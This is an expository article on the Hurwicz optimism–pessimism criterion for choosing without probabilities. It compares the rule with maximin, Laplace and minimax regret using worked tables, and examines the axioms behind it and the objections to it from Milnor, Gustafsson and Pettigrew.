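# The Hurwicz criterion for decisions under ignorance

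## How the rule works and how it differs from its rivals

The Hurwicz criterion is a rule for choosing among actions when the chooser can list the possible outcomes but has no probabilities for them. It scores each action by a weighted average of its best and worst possible results and recommends the action with the highest score. The more optimistic the chooser, the more weight the best result gets. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed the rule in 1951, and decision theory courses still cover it alongside four rivals that often recommend different actions.

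### Choosing without probabilities

Decision theorists set out a decision under ignorance as a table. Each row is an act, something the chooser can do. Each column is a state, a way the world might turn out. The cell where they meet gives the utility of the outcome, a number that is higher the better the chooser likes that outcome. In an example from UC Davis lecture notes, a patient with an injured knee can have surgery or take an experimental drug. Surgery ends in either full recovery (utility 100) or a loss of mobility (0), and the drug ends in either full recovery or serious side effects (75). Each treatment may or may not work, so there are four states.

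| | Both would work | Only surgery would work | Only the drug would work | Neither would work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Drug | 100 | 75 | 100 | 75 |

Suppose the patient knows that surgery succeeds with probability p and the drug with probability q. This is a decision under risk, and the standard advice is to maximise expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. Surgery has an expected utility of 100p and the drug 100q + 75(1 − q), so surgery is better when p is greater than 3/4 + q/4. For example, if p is 0.95 and q is 0.1, surgery has an expected utility of 95 and the drug 77.5.

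A patient who has no idea what p and q are cannot begin this calculation, even with the full table. This is a decision under ignorance, which many authors call a decision "under uncertainty". The economist Frank Knight drew a similar distinction in 1921. According to Zappia's *On measurable uncertainty and the fight for taking uncertainty seriously in economics* (2022), Knight used "risk" only for cases where people can calculate a probability, from the symmetry of a die or from long records, and held that in other cases they can only form estimates.

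Four of the five classical rules for decisions under ignorance can each be stated in a sentence or two. Let u(a, s) be the utility of act a in state s.

- Maximin, from the statistician Abraham Wald, says to choose the act whose worst outcome is best. It maximises minₛ u(a, s).
- Maximax says to choose the act whose best outcome is best. It maximises maxₛ u(a, s).
- The Laplace rule gives all n states the same probability and maximises expected utility, which then equals the plain average (1/n) Σₛ u(a, s).
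- Minimax regret, from the statistician Leonard Savage, says to choose the act whose largest regret is smallest. The regret of act a in state s is its shortfall from the best act in that state, r(a, s) = max_b u(b, s) − u(a, s), where b ranges over all the acts.

For the knee patient, every rule except maximax favours the drug, which has the better worst outcome (75 against 0), the better average (87.5 against 50) and the smaller maximum regret (25 against 100). Maximax ranks the two treatments equally. In general, the rules suit different temperaments and jobs. TU Delft's lecture slides *Games Against Nature* (2010) recommend maximin to people responsible for health or safety, and minimax regret to elected politicians, who may have to justify a decision afterwards.

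### Hurwicz's notes of 1951

Wald proposed maximin in 1945, only a few years before Hurwicz took it up, as part of an approach that treated statistics as making decisions instead of drawing inferences. Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, reports that it still dominates modern robust optimisation. The regret rule was newer. Savage's paper on it, "The Theory of Statistical Decision", came out in 1951, and Boot (1965), in *Decision criteria*, cites it alongside a mimeographed 1951 note by Hurwicz.

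That note belonged to a series of discussion papers from the Cowles Commission, a group of mathematically minded economists with close ties to the University of Chicago. The blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* traces the sequence of papers. Hurwicz first put the rule in its now usual form in February 1951, in the three-page Statistics No. 356, "A Class of Criteria for Decision-Making under Ignorance". He followed it at the end of the year with Statistics No. 370, "Optimality Criteria for Decision-Making under Ignorance", which covers the wider family of rules that depend only on an act's best and worst outcomes. Hurwicz had in mind situations where the evidence is too sparse to support any probabilities.

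According to Zappia, Hurwicz objected to maximin's pessimism. The rule ranks acts only by their worst outcomes, however good the others may be. In an example from Pittarelli's (2013) *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities*, one act has a utility between 4.8 and 6, and another has a utility between 4.7 and 950. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 944 to raise the worst-case utility by 0.1.

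Hurwicz's remedy was to let the best outcome count as well. Choose a number λ between 0 and 1, the optimism parameter, and give each act the Hurwicz score

H(a) = λ · maxₛ u(a, s) + (1 − λ) · minₛ u(a, s).

The rule is to choose an act with the highest score. The chooser can set λ, the degree of optimism, to any value from 0 to 1. The rule is maximin when λ = 0 and maximax when λ = 1. In Pittarelli's case, the second act scores higher whenever λ exceeds 0.1/944.1, or about one in ten thousand.

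Most authors write α for the parameter, but they disagree on which outcome it multiplies. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) puts α on the best outcome, as do Hope, Kosheleva and Kreinovich, for whom α = 1 describes an absolute optimist. Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, puts it on the worst and calls it a pessimism index. Pittarelli and the UC Davis notes also put it on the worst. Confusing the two conventions can change which act the criterion recommends. For example, the UC Davis notes give two acts with utilities (8, 1, 0) and (6, 2, 3). With a weight of 0.8 on the worst outcome, they score 1.6 and 2.8, so the second act wins. With 0.8 on the best, they score 6.4 and 5.2, so the first wins. Here λ is always the weight on the best outcome, and results from authors with the opposite convention appear with λ = 1 − α.

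Savage published a rival theory soon afterwards, in 1954. It holds that anyone with consistent preferences acts as if they had personal probabilities for every state, so expected utility is always available and ignorance in Hurwicz's sense never arises. Most economists adopted it, partly, according to Zappia, because the rules of Wald and Hurwicz looked ad hoc without a set of postulates about rational behaviour to justify them. Hurwicz was already trying to supply such postulates in No. 370, and Arrow and Hurwicz (2011) published the finished theorem in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*. It shows that, under a few plausible axioms, only each act's best and worst outcomes matter.

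### Two worked tables

Milnor (1951) studied rules of this kind axiomatically in *Games Against Nature*, and writers usually credit Milnor with a small table in which four of the rules each select a different act. The first four columns of numbers are the utilities, and the other columns are derived from them.

| Act | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | Average | Worst | Best | Hurwicz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
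| Row 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5/4 | 0 | 2 | 2λ |
| Row 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4λ |
| Row 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3λ |

Row 1 wins under the Laplace rule because its utilities add up to 5, while those of every other row add up to 4. Row 2 wins under maximin because it is the only row that never yields 0. Under the Hurwicz rule, rows 1, 3 and 4 each score λ times their best outcome, since their worst outcome is 0. Row 3 scores 4λ, the highest of the three whenever λ is above 0. Row 2 scores 1 for any λ, because its best and worst outcomes are both 1. Row 3 therefore wins when λ is above 1/4, row 2 wins when λ is below 1/4, and they tie at exactly 1/4.

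Calculating regret takes one more step, which is to subtract each utility from the best one available in the same state. The best utility is 2 in the first state, 4 in the second and 1 in each of the last two.

| Act | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Row 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Row 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

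Minimax regret selects row 4, which is never more than 1 short of the best act in any state. Row 2, the cautious choice under maximin, falls short by 3 if the second state occurs. As Denœux points out, the other four rules compute an act's value from its own row alone, whereas an act's regret also depends on the other available acts.

On Milnor's table the Hurwicz rule does nothing more than switch between the maximin choice and the maximax choice as λ crosses 1/4. It can also select an act that neither extreme rule would. Suppose there are two states and three acts, with utilities (10, 0), (3, 3) and (8, 2). Maximax selects the first and maximin the second. The Hurwicz scores are

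- first act: 10λ
- second act: 3
- third act: 8λ + 2(1 − λ) = 2 + 6λ.

The third act beats the second when 2 + 6λ > 3, so when λ > 1/6, and it beats the first when 2 + 6λ > 10λ, so when λ < 1/2. Anywhere between 1/6 and 1/2 the compromise wins. At λ = 0.3, for instance, the scores are 3, 3 and 3.8. (With only two states the Laplace average is the same thing as a Hurwicz score with λ = 1/2, which is why the Laplace rule ranks the first and third acts equal, at 5 each.)

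A rough idea of λ is often enough to make a choice, then, but not always. Denœux gives an example with three stocks whose payoffs depend on three economic scenarios. The cautious stock pays (37, 25, 23), the bold one (4, 96, 1), and the third (22, 76, 25). At λ = 1/2 the third beats the bold one by only 49 to 48.5. Solving the inequalities as above shows that the third is best for every λ from 0.025 up to about 0.51. A fairly pessimistic investor can therefore choose it without knowing λ precisely, but one near the middle of the scale needs to know λ to within about a hundredth.

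### Measuring utility and optimism

The Hurwicz rule takes a weighted average of an option's best and worst outcomes, so it needs utilities measured on an interval scale. On such a scale, like the Celsius scale for temperature, the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, but comparisons between differences are meaningful. Maximin and maximax require only that the chooser can rank the outcomes.

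Squaring each utility in the last three-act table preserves the order of the outcomes. The acts become (100, 0), (9, 9) and (64, 4), and at λ = 0.3 their scores are 30, 9 and 22, so the rule now chooses the first act instead of the third. If the utilities represented only the order of the outcomes, both sets would be equally legitimate and the rule would give no definite answer.

Hurwicz relied on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's method for obtaining cardinal utilities. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. The utility of a middling outcome is the probability p at which the chooser is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The chooser must be able to think about lotteries with known odds, but does not need to assign odds to the states in the decision table. The resulting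 utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit, so in one exercise the UC Davis notes multiply utilities of 3/4, 2/3 and 2/5 by 60 to remove the fractions.

Rescaling of that kind is harmless if it covers the whole table. Multiply every utility by a positive number k and add m. An act's best outcome becomes k · max + m and its worst k · min + m, so its new score is

λ(k · max + m) + (1 − λ)(k · min + m) = k · H(a) + m.

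Every score changes in the same way, so the order of the acts stays the same without any adjustment to λ. With k = 5 and m = 20, the three acts above become (70, 20), (35, 35) and (60, 30), and their scores at λ = 0.3 go from 3, 3 and 3.8 to 35, 35 and 39.

The rule does not supply λ, and Hope and colleagues note that it may differ from one person to the next, so someone has to find each chooser's λ by asking. The simplest question is what sure utility c the chooser finds exactly as good as an act that yields utility 1 in some states and 0 in the others, when the chooser has no idea which state is actual. The act's Hurwicz score is λ · 1 + (1 − λ) · 0 = λ. The sure utility has the same best and worst outcome, so its score is c, and therefore c = λ. In practice one would close in on c by steps. For example, someone who prefers a sure 0.5 to the act, but prefers the act to a sure 0.2, has a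 λ between 0.2 and 0.5.

In *Economic Decision Making under Interval Uncertainty*, Urenda and Kreinovich ask a similar question about money, namely how much a person would pay for an option when they know only the lowest and highest gain it might bring. To find λ, which is a sure utility, the amount of money has to be converted to utility. Suppose someone would exchange an option worth either $0 or $100, odds unknown, for $20 in cash. If they also regard $20 as just as good as a 30 per cent chance of $100, then $20 has a utility of 0.3 on the scale where $100 has 1, and their λ is 0.3. Calculating λ directly from the dollar amounts would give 0.2, which mistakes an ordinary dislike of risk for pessimism about the unknown.

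A second question can check the first answer. If an act has best outcome B and worst outcome W, the sure utility c that the person finds equally good should be λB + (1 − λ)W, which gives λ = (c − W)/(B − W). For example, a person with λ = 0.3 should find an act that yields either 10 or 2 exactly as good as a sure 4.4. If their answer is far from 4.4, the Hurwicz score with a fixed λ is the wrong model of how they choose.

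## Which axioms lead to the rule and which it breaks

Hurwicz's theorem shows that anyone who accepts four conditions must rank acts by their best and worst outcomes. It does not establish that λ is fixed, which is a strong assumption. Milnor found the extra conditions under which the ranking uses a weighted average of the two outcomes with a fixed weight λ. Milnor's paper also lists ten axioms, and the main objections to the rule are that it breaks two of them.

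### Why only the best and worst outcomes matter

Arrow and Hurwicz published their version of the theorem in 1972. They wanted to describe complete ignorance without assuming a fixed list of states, because someone who knows nothing about the world has no reason to divide it into states in one way rather than another. Their conditions, restated for rankings of acts, are as follows.

- Consistent ranking: the chooser can rank all the acts, with ties allowed, and the ranking of two acts does not depend on which others are available.
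- Symmetry: relabelling the acts or the states makes no difference.
- Duplication invariance: splitting one state into two with identical outcomes does not change the ranking.
- Dominance: an act that is at least as good as another in every state ranks no lower, and an act that is better in every state ranks higher. The second half is the weak dominance principle.

Duplication invariance is the most important axiom in deriving the Hurwicz criterion, and Denœux uses an investment example to show what can happen without it. Under the Laplace rule, a stock that pays (49, 70, 2) narrowly loses to one that pays (22, 76, 25), with an average of 40.3 against 41. If the first economic scenario is split into two, one with life on Mars and one without, the averages become 42.5 and 36.25. The Laplace rule then selects the first stock, although life on Mars has no bearing on either stock.

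The proof for three states is short and follows the simplified version in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*. The symbol ~ means "exactly as good as". The proof starts with two acts, (m, x, M) and (m, y, M), which have the same worst outcome m and the same best outcome M. The middle outcomes x and y can lie anywhere between m and M.

1. With only two states, (m, M) ~ (M, m). Swapping the labels of the states turns each act into the other, so symmetry rules out a preference for either.
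2. Split the second state in two. By duplication invariance, (m, M, M) ~ (M, m, m).
3. By symmetry, (M, m, m) ~ (m, m, M). It follows that (m, M, M) ~ (m, m, M).
4. By dominance, (m, x, M) ranks no higher than (m, M, M) and no lower than (m, m, M). Those two tie, so (m, x, M) ties with both of them. The same goes for (m, y, M), and therefore (m, x, M) ~ (m, y, M).

The third step is surprising because it shows that an act yielding the best outcome in two of three states is no better than one yielding it in a single state. With more than three states the argument is the same, except that step 2 splits the second state into more pieces. The theorem also covers acts with different extremes. An act ranks higher than another if its worst and best outcomes are both better, because (m′, m′, M′) is better than (m, m, M) in every state when m′ > m and M′ > M.

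Under the Hurwicz criterion, (0, 1, 100) ties with (0, 99, 100), even though the second option is never worse and sometimes much better. In *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, Gustafsson (2022) treats such ties as a reason to reject duplication invariance.

Step 1 tacitly assumes that either utility could occur in either state. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, consider a firm for which every possible payoff in a recession is lower than every possible payoff in a boom. Symmetry then doesn't apply to swaps of payoffs between the two states, because no such swap is possible. They show that a rule that depends only on the payoff in the boom satisfies all of Milnor's axioms for maximin.

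Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis (2010), in *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance*, reach the same conclusion without using states. They describe an act only by its set of possible outcomes. Besides consistent choice, they need one axiom: if every outcome of one act is at least as good as every outcome of another, then adding the same extra outcome to both cannot make the first act worse than the second. For example, {0, 5} is at least as good as {0}, so adding the outcome 10 to both shows that {0, 5, 10} is at least as good as {0, 10}. Likewise, {10} is at least as good as {5, 10}, so adding the outcome 0 to both shows that {0, 10} is at least as good as {0, 5, 10}. The two sets therefore tie, and the middle outcome makes no difference. Someone who doubts duplication invariance can still use this argument to conclude that only the best and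 worst outcomes matter, provided they accept that nothing about an act matters except its set of possible outcomes.

### From a family of rules to a single weight

Many rules depend only on an act's best and worst outcomes. One, which Ben Larbi and colleagues discuss, ranks acts by their worst outcomes and uses the best outcomes only to break ties. Another, for positive utilities, ranks acts by √(mM), the geometric mean of the two extremes. Milnor's *Games Against Nature*, a 1951 RAND Corporation memorandum published in 1954, used two further axioms to single out the Hurwicz rule.

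Under continuity, a ranking that holds for every table in a sequence cannot reverse in the limit. The tie-breaking rule violates this axiom because it ranks (c, 1) above (0, 5) for every c between 0 and 1 but ranks (0, 1) below (0, 5).

Under linearity, multiplying every entry in the table by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every entry, does not change the ranking of the acts. The geometric mean violates this axiom. An act that yields 1 or 9 has a geometric mean of 3, so it ties with a sure 3. Adding 7 to every entry breaks the tie, because the act then yields 8 or 16 and scores about 11.3, against a sure 10.

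Milnor's argument starts from the comparison already used to measure optimism, between the act (0, 1) and sure utilities. The chooser ranks a sure 0 no higher than this act, and any sure utility above 1 higher. Let λ be the point between 0 and 1 where the ranking changes over. By continuity the chooser is indifferent at that point, so (0, 1) ~ (λ, λ). Linearity then permits stretching both acts by M − m and shifting them by m, which gives

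(m, M) ~ a sure utility of λ(M − m) + m = λM + (1 − λ)m.

The first theorem implies that every act with worst outcome m and best outcome M ties with (m, M), and therefore with a sure utility equal to the act's Hurwicz score. Weak dominance ranks sure utilities by size, so acts rank by their scores. The same λ applies to every act because linearity extends one comparison, between (0, 1) and a sure utility, to all the others.

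Maskin (1979) showed in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* that even without continuity, the chosen acts must still have the highest Hurwicz score for some λ, as long as both halves of the dominance condition hold. Dropping continuity only allows a rule to choose among acts that tie for the highest score, as the tie-breaking rule above does with λ = 0.

Linearity matters far more. It relies on utilities derived from preferences over lotteries, and Maskin finds it a little odd for a theory that rejects probabilities to rest on axioms about them. Maskin therefore also considers choosers whose decisions may depend only on how the outcomes are ranked. If we also require that the chooser not always act as though the best possible outcome will occur, maximin is the only rule left.

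### Milnor's ten axioms

Milnor used ten axioms to compare the Hurwicz rule with maximin, minimax regret and the Laplace rule. The table states each axiom in plain words and shows which rules satisfy it. The entries apply to finitely many states and, for the Hurwicz rule, to λ above 0.

| Axiom | Requirement | Laplace | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The available acts have a complete ranking without cycles | yes | yes | yes | yes |
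| Symmetry | Labels of acts and states do not matter | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak dominance | An act that is better in every state ranks higher | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Continuity | Rankings do not reverse in the limit | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Linearity | Rescaling or shifting the whole table changes nothing | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Row adjunction | A new act does not change the ranking of the old ones | yes | yes | yes | no |
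| Special row adjunction | The same, but only for a new act that does not beat all the old ones in any state | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Column linearity | Adding the same number to every act in one state changes nothing | yes | no | no | yes |
| Duplication invariance | Splitting a state into identical copies changes nothing | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Convexity | An even mixture of two tied acts ranks no lower than they do | yes | yes | no | yes |

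With infinitely many states, even weak dominance can fail. *Characterizing cautious choice* (Mosquera, Borm and colleagues, 2008) gives an example in which the acts and the states are both numbered by the integers, and act a has utility arctan(a − s) in state s. Every act has utilities arbitrarily close to −π/2 and to π/2, so maximin and the Hurwicz rule both rank all the acts equal, although act 2 is better than act 1 in every state.

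No rule satisfies all ten axioms. In fact six of them already conflict, namely ordering, symmetry, weak dominance, row adjunction, column linearity and duplication invariance. Step 3 of the earlier proof, with m = 0 and M = 1, gives (0, 1, 1) ~ (0, 0, 1). These acts differ only in the second state. Column linearity allows adding any number to both of them in the first state or the third, so raising the second utility from 0 to 1 makes no difference whatever the other two utilities are. By symmetry, the same is true of the first and third utilities. Raise them one at a time, and

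(0, 0, 0) ~ (1, 0, 0) ~ (1, 1, 0) ~ (1, 1, 1).

But the last act is better than the first in every state, which contradicts weak dominance.

All four rules satisfy ordering, symmetry and weak dominance, so each has to break one of the other three axioms. Minimax regret breaks row adjunction, the Laplace rule breaks duplication invariance, and maximin and the Hurwicz rule break column linearity. The TU Delft slides favour the Laplace rule because they treat row adjunction as particularly important, column linearity as less important and duplication invariance as unimportant. Arrow and Hurwicz would almost certainly have disagreed, because they considered duplication invariance part of what ignorance means.

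### Column linearity

With λ = 1/4, the act (2, 1) scores 1.25 and the act (4, 0) scores 1, so the first is better. Adding 4 to both acts in the second state gives (2, 5) and (4, 4), which score 2.75 and 4, so the second is now better.

The TU Delft slides call this axiom "bonus invariance". If every act receives the same bonus in some state, the bonus should not affect the choice. In the example, switching from the first act to the second gains 2 in the first state and loses 1 in the second, with or without the bonus.

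Anyone who maximises expected utility obeys the axiom. If the second state has probability p, the bonus adds 4p to the expected utility of both acts and does not change the difference between them. This argument requires probabilities. Without them, a cautious chooser, who cares especially about how bad things could get, has a reason to switch, because the bonus changes which state is bad. Before the bonus it is the second state, where (2, 1) does better, and afterwards it is the first, where the other act does better. Puppe and Schlag, who have no stake in the Hurwicz rule, say that column linearity has "little intuitive appeal".

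They replace it with the independence axiom, following the statistician Herman Chernoff, and in this form the objection is harder to answer. Suppose a fair coin toss determines whether the chooser gets to choose. On heads, they pick between (2, 1) and (4, 0). On tails, they get (0, 4) regardless. If they have to commit themselves before the toss, averaging over the two outcomes turns the options into (1, 2.5) and (2, 2), which score 1.375 and 2 at λ = 1/4, so they plan to take (4, 0). But once the coin has landed heads, (2, 1) scores 1.25 and (4, 0) scores 1, so they prefer (2, 1). They abandon their plan even though they have learned nothing about the states from the toss.

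A defender can reply that the outcome on tails made the second state safe enough to neglect, and that this protection is gone after heads. That explains the change of mind, but such a person still cannot rely on their own plans. Maximin has the same problem with the same numbers. Stoye (2011) derives Bayesian expected utility, maximin, the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret within one framework, which has several models of the world that each give probabilities, but no probabilities for the models themselves. In that framework, independence is the axiom that selects minimax regret over maximin.

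A related condition in Maskin's paper says that adding a state in which all acts have the same outcome should not affect the choice. The Hurwicz rule breaks this too. At λ = 1/4, (2, 2) beats (4, 1) by 2 to 1.75. If a third state is added in which both acts yield 0, (4, 1, 0) beats (2, 2, 0) by 1 to 0.5. The chooser becomes bolder when faced with a possible disaster they cannot influence, because both acts then have the same worst outcome and differ only in their best.

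### Convexity

Suppose at most one of two drilling sites has oil. Buying the first site is the act (1, 0, 0) and buying the second is (0, 1, 0), where the third state is that neither has oil. Both acts score λ. If half the oil has half the utility, a half share in each site is the act (½, ½, 0), which scores λ/2. So for every λ above 0, the rule ranks the half shares below either site alone. This violates convexity, which requires the half shares to rank at least as high.

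The example depends on the third state, in which both sites are dry. If it were certain that one of the two sites had oil, the half shares would guarantee ½, and anyone with λ below ½ would prefer them to a single site. With the third state included, splitting the purchase halves the best outcome without improving the worst.

Mosquera and colleagues explain the appeal of convexity with a coin toss: someone who finds two acts equally good should not mind letting a coin decide between them. With a literal coin, the Hurwicz chooser has a possible defence. Before the toss, they have an even chance of each act, and both acts are worth λ, so if they average the two values, the toss is also worth λ. The lower figure of λ/2 comes from averaging over the coin within each state first and then applying the Hurwicz rule. But this defence does not apply to the half shares in the drilling sites, because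 they involve no coin.

A more general defence is that convexity relies on the thought that the half shares make up for a smaller prize with a better chance of winning one, and ignorance rules out that kind of reasoning. If the first two states were equally likely, the half shares would double the chance of finding oil and halve the payoff, so the expected utility would be the same. Without probabilities, a chooser can say only that the half shares pay off in two states instead of one, and under symmetry, duplication invariance and dominance the number of such states makes no difference. Anyone who accepts the Arrow–Hurwicz conditions and gives the best outcome a constant positive weight therefore has to reject convexity.

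Some authors describe convexity as aversion to ambiguity, meaning a dislike of unknown odds, although Puppe and Schlag avoid the label because it lacks a formal definition. If the axiom does express this dislike, it describes one attitude among several, and an optimist need not share it.

### What maximin and minimax regret give up

Maximin satisfies every axiom on Milnor's list that the Hurwicz rule satisfies, and it also satisfies convexity. In the drilling example, convexity requires λ/2 to be at least λ, which is possible only if λ = 0, where the Hurwicz rule is the same as maximin. Someone who prefers the Hurwicz rule to maximin therefore needs a reason from outside the list.

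Ben Larbi and colleagues offer one in a stricter version of their axiom. If every outcome of one act is strictly better than every outcome of another, then adding the same outcome to both must leave the first act strictly better. For example, {10} is better than {5}, so {0, 10} should be better than {0, 5}. Maximin violates this axiom by ranking the last two equal, because each has a worst outcome of 0. Maximax violates it when the added outcome is the best in both acts. The Hurwicz rule satisfies it whenever λ is strictly between 0 and 1. The stricter axiom formalizes Hurwicz's original complaint about pessimism, and many people will give it more weight than convexity.

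Minimax regret satisfies both axioms that the Hurwicz rule breaks, but it breaks row adjunction. In Denœux's investment example, the stock that pays (49, 70, 2) has a largest regret of 26, and the one that pays (22, 76, 25) has a largest regret of 27, so minimax regret selects the first. If a new stock that pays (0, 100, 0) becomes available, its largest regret is 49, so minimax regret does not select it. But the new stock raises the best available payoff in the second scenario from 96 to 100, which raises the first stock's largest regret from 26 to 30. The investor therefore switches to the second stock, whose largest regret arises in the first scenario and is still 27.

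A supporter of minimax regret can say that the new stock changes how much the investor might miss out on. That is a fair answer if missing out is itself a harm. If only the money matters, the investor has switched stocks because of an offer they were always going to turn down, which cannot happen under the Hurwicz rule.

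## Should the outcomes between best and worst count?

None of Milnor's ten axioms requires more than weak dominance, which requires preferring one act to another only if it is better in every state. Many decision theorists also accept strong dominance, which requires preferring an act that is better in some state and worse in none. The most serious objection to the Hurwicz rule is that it violates strong dominance.

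### The strong dominance objection

Suppose a farmer is choosing between two kinds of seed. Both yield nothing in a drought and 10 tonnes in a wet year. In an ordinary year the first yields 9 tonnes and the second 2. If utility is proportional to the harvest, we can write the utilities of the two acts as (0, 9, 10) and (0, 2, 10). The objection has three premises.

1. If one act is never worse than another and sometimes better, a rational chooser prefers it. As Gustafsson puts the reason, such an act has an advantage and no disadvantage.
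2. The first seed is never worse than the second, and it is better in an ordinary year.
3. The Hurwicz rule scores both seeds at 10λ, so it ranks them equal whatever λ is.

The rule therefore treats two acts as equal even though a rational chooser must prefer one to the other. Only the first premise is open to dispute. Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, points out that even expected utility theory can violate strong dominance, because someone who gives an ordinary year probability zero is indifferent between the seeds. But that person is certain there will be no ordinary year, while the farmer has no evidence against one. Bayesians usually hold that people without evidence should give every state some positive probability.

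The number of middle states makes no difference either. With a hundred states, the act (0, 1, 1, …, 1) succeeds in 99 and the act (1, 0, 0, …, 0) succeeds in one, yet both score λ. Neither dominates the other, but by symmetry (1, 0, 0, …, 0) is exactly as good as (0, …, 0, 1), and (0, 1, 1, …, 1) is better than (0, …, 0, 1) in 98 states and worse in none.

A defender of the rule has a good answer to the hundred-state case. The first state might be that a jar is empty, and the other 99 that it holds one marble, two marbles and so on. Someone could instead have listed two states, "empty" and "not empty", and the acts would then be (0, 1) and (1, 0), which look equally good. Counting states is informative only if each deserves similar weight, and without probabilities we can't tell how much weight any of them deserves. A reader's comment under *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making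 under massive uncertainty* makes this point about middle cases in general, though the commenter concludes that no adequate rule exists without probabilities. Maskin thinks duplication invariance captures the idea of complete ignorance better than any other condition.

This answer works less well for the seeds. The farmer needs to know only that an ordinary year deserves some weight, not how much. A defender of the tie has to argue that giving ordinary years any weight causes problems in other cases.

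### Gustafsson's impossibility theorem

Gustafsson proves that no rule for decisions under ignorance can satisfy strong dominance together with symmetry, duplication invariance, row adjunction and transitivity (if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z).

The proof needs only three acts, (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 1), and it begins like the proof that only the extremes matter. Symmetry and duplication invariance give (2, 1, 1) ~ (1, 2, 2), and symmetry alone gives (1, 2, 2) ~ (2, 2, 1). Row adjunction preserves both ties when all three acts are available, so (2, 1, 1) ~ (2, 2, 1) by transitivity. But (2, 2, 1) is better than (2, 1, 1) in the second state and equal in the others, so strong dominance ranks it higher, contradicting the tie.

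Gustafsson argues that symmetry does not presuppose the Laplace rule, because maximin, minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule also satisfy symmetry, yet following them in other decisions does not amount to treating the states as equally likely. Symmetry might seem to presuppose the Laplace rule because a chooser with probabilities would be indifferent between (2, 1) and (1, 2) only if the two states were equally likely.

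Critics of the Laplace rule usually object that its recommendations depend on how the states are divided. Gustafsson argues that this objection would count against every plausible rule. The other four conditions are all plausible, so any plausible rule has to give up duplication invariance, which makes its recommendations depend on the division too. The Hurwicz rule avoids the objection only by violating strong dominance.

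The theorem does not settle which condition to give up. Nehring (2009) argues in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* that sensible choice under ambiguity depends on context and can legitimately break the usual consistency conditions, which would count against row adjunction. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz lists other doubts in his blog post *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*. Some people think that risk-averse choosers may break strong dominance, and that politeness can justify breaking row adjunction, as when a guest takes the middle-sized slice of cake only because a larger one is left on the plate. But Schwarz observes that the proof works just as well for a chooser who cares only about immediate pleasure, and who therefore has no reason to be polite for its own sake.

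Most people will end up choosing between strong dominance and duplication invariance. Strong dominance is more compelling because it compares two acts within a single table and doesn't depend on any view about what ignorance is. Duplication invariance relates choices in different tables, and it is compelling only if the chooser has no reason to prefer one way of dividing the states over another.

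### Breaking ties by dominance

The smallest repair is to keep the Hurwicz score but break a tie in favour of an act that dominates the other. The farmer then buys the first seed. But this rule makes indifference intransitive. The three acts in the proof all score 1 + λ, and (2, 2, 1) now beats (2, 1, 1), while (1, 2, 2) still ties with both. Someone who holds (2, 2, 1) therefore has no objection to swapping it for (1, 2, 2), or to then swapping that for (2, 1, 1), even though they consider (2, 1, 1) worse than the act they started with.

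Pettigrew mentions a version that keeps the ranking unchanged but forbids choosing dominated acts. If only (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2) are available, the chooser may take either. If (2, 2, 1) becomes available, the chooser may no longer take (2, 1, 1) but may still take (1, 2, 2). That seems tolerable, since (2, 2, 1) dominates (2, 1, 1).

More seriously, the repair helps only with exact ties. In an example adapted from Pettigrew, one act has payoffs (1, 1.01, 1000.01) and another has (0.99, 999.99, 1000). The first act scores 0.01 more whatever λ is, and neither act dominates, so the repaired rule still requires the first. The chooser gives up almost 999 in the middle state to gain 0.01 in each of the others. If the middle state matters enough to break ties, it is hard to see why a difference there should never outweigh a difference of 0.01 in the other states.

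One could look for a different rule that keeps duplication invariance and strong dominance but requires only strict preference, not indifference, to be transitive. Congar and Maniquet's *A trichotomy of attitudes for decision-making under complete ignorance* shows that only three such criteria remain if we also require that rescaling utilities makes no difference and that changing an outcome two acts share does not affect how they compare. The "protective" criterion ignores the states in which two acts have the same outcome and then compares their worst remaining outcomes. The "hazardous" criterion does the same with the best outcomes, and the "neutral" one prefers an act only when the other two agree. None has an adjustable degree of optimism. The repaired Hurwicz rule is not among the three because, like the original, it breaks the requirement about shared outcomes.

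Maskin instead weakens duplication invariance so that it applies only when no two acts share an outcome. This blocks Gustafsson's proof at the step where (2, 1) and (1, 2) become (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2), because the two acts share both of their outcomes. If choices may depend only on how the outcomes are ranked, then strong dominance and a few other conditions leave two rules. Lexicographic maximin compares the worst outcomes, then the second-worst if those tie, and so on. Lexicographic maximax does the same starting from the best outcomes. Again, neither rule keeps the compromise between optimism and pessimism that was the point of Hurwicz's proposal.

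### Weighting every outcome

Pettigrew's own solution is to give weight to all the outcomes. List an act's utilities from best to worst, u₁ ≥ u₂ ≥ … ≥ uₙ, and choose weights λ₁, …, λₙ that are at least 0 and add up to 1. The generalised Hurwicz score is

λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ.

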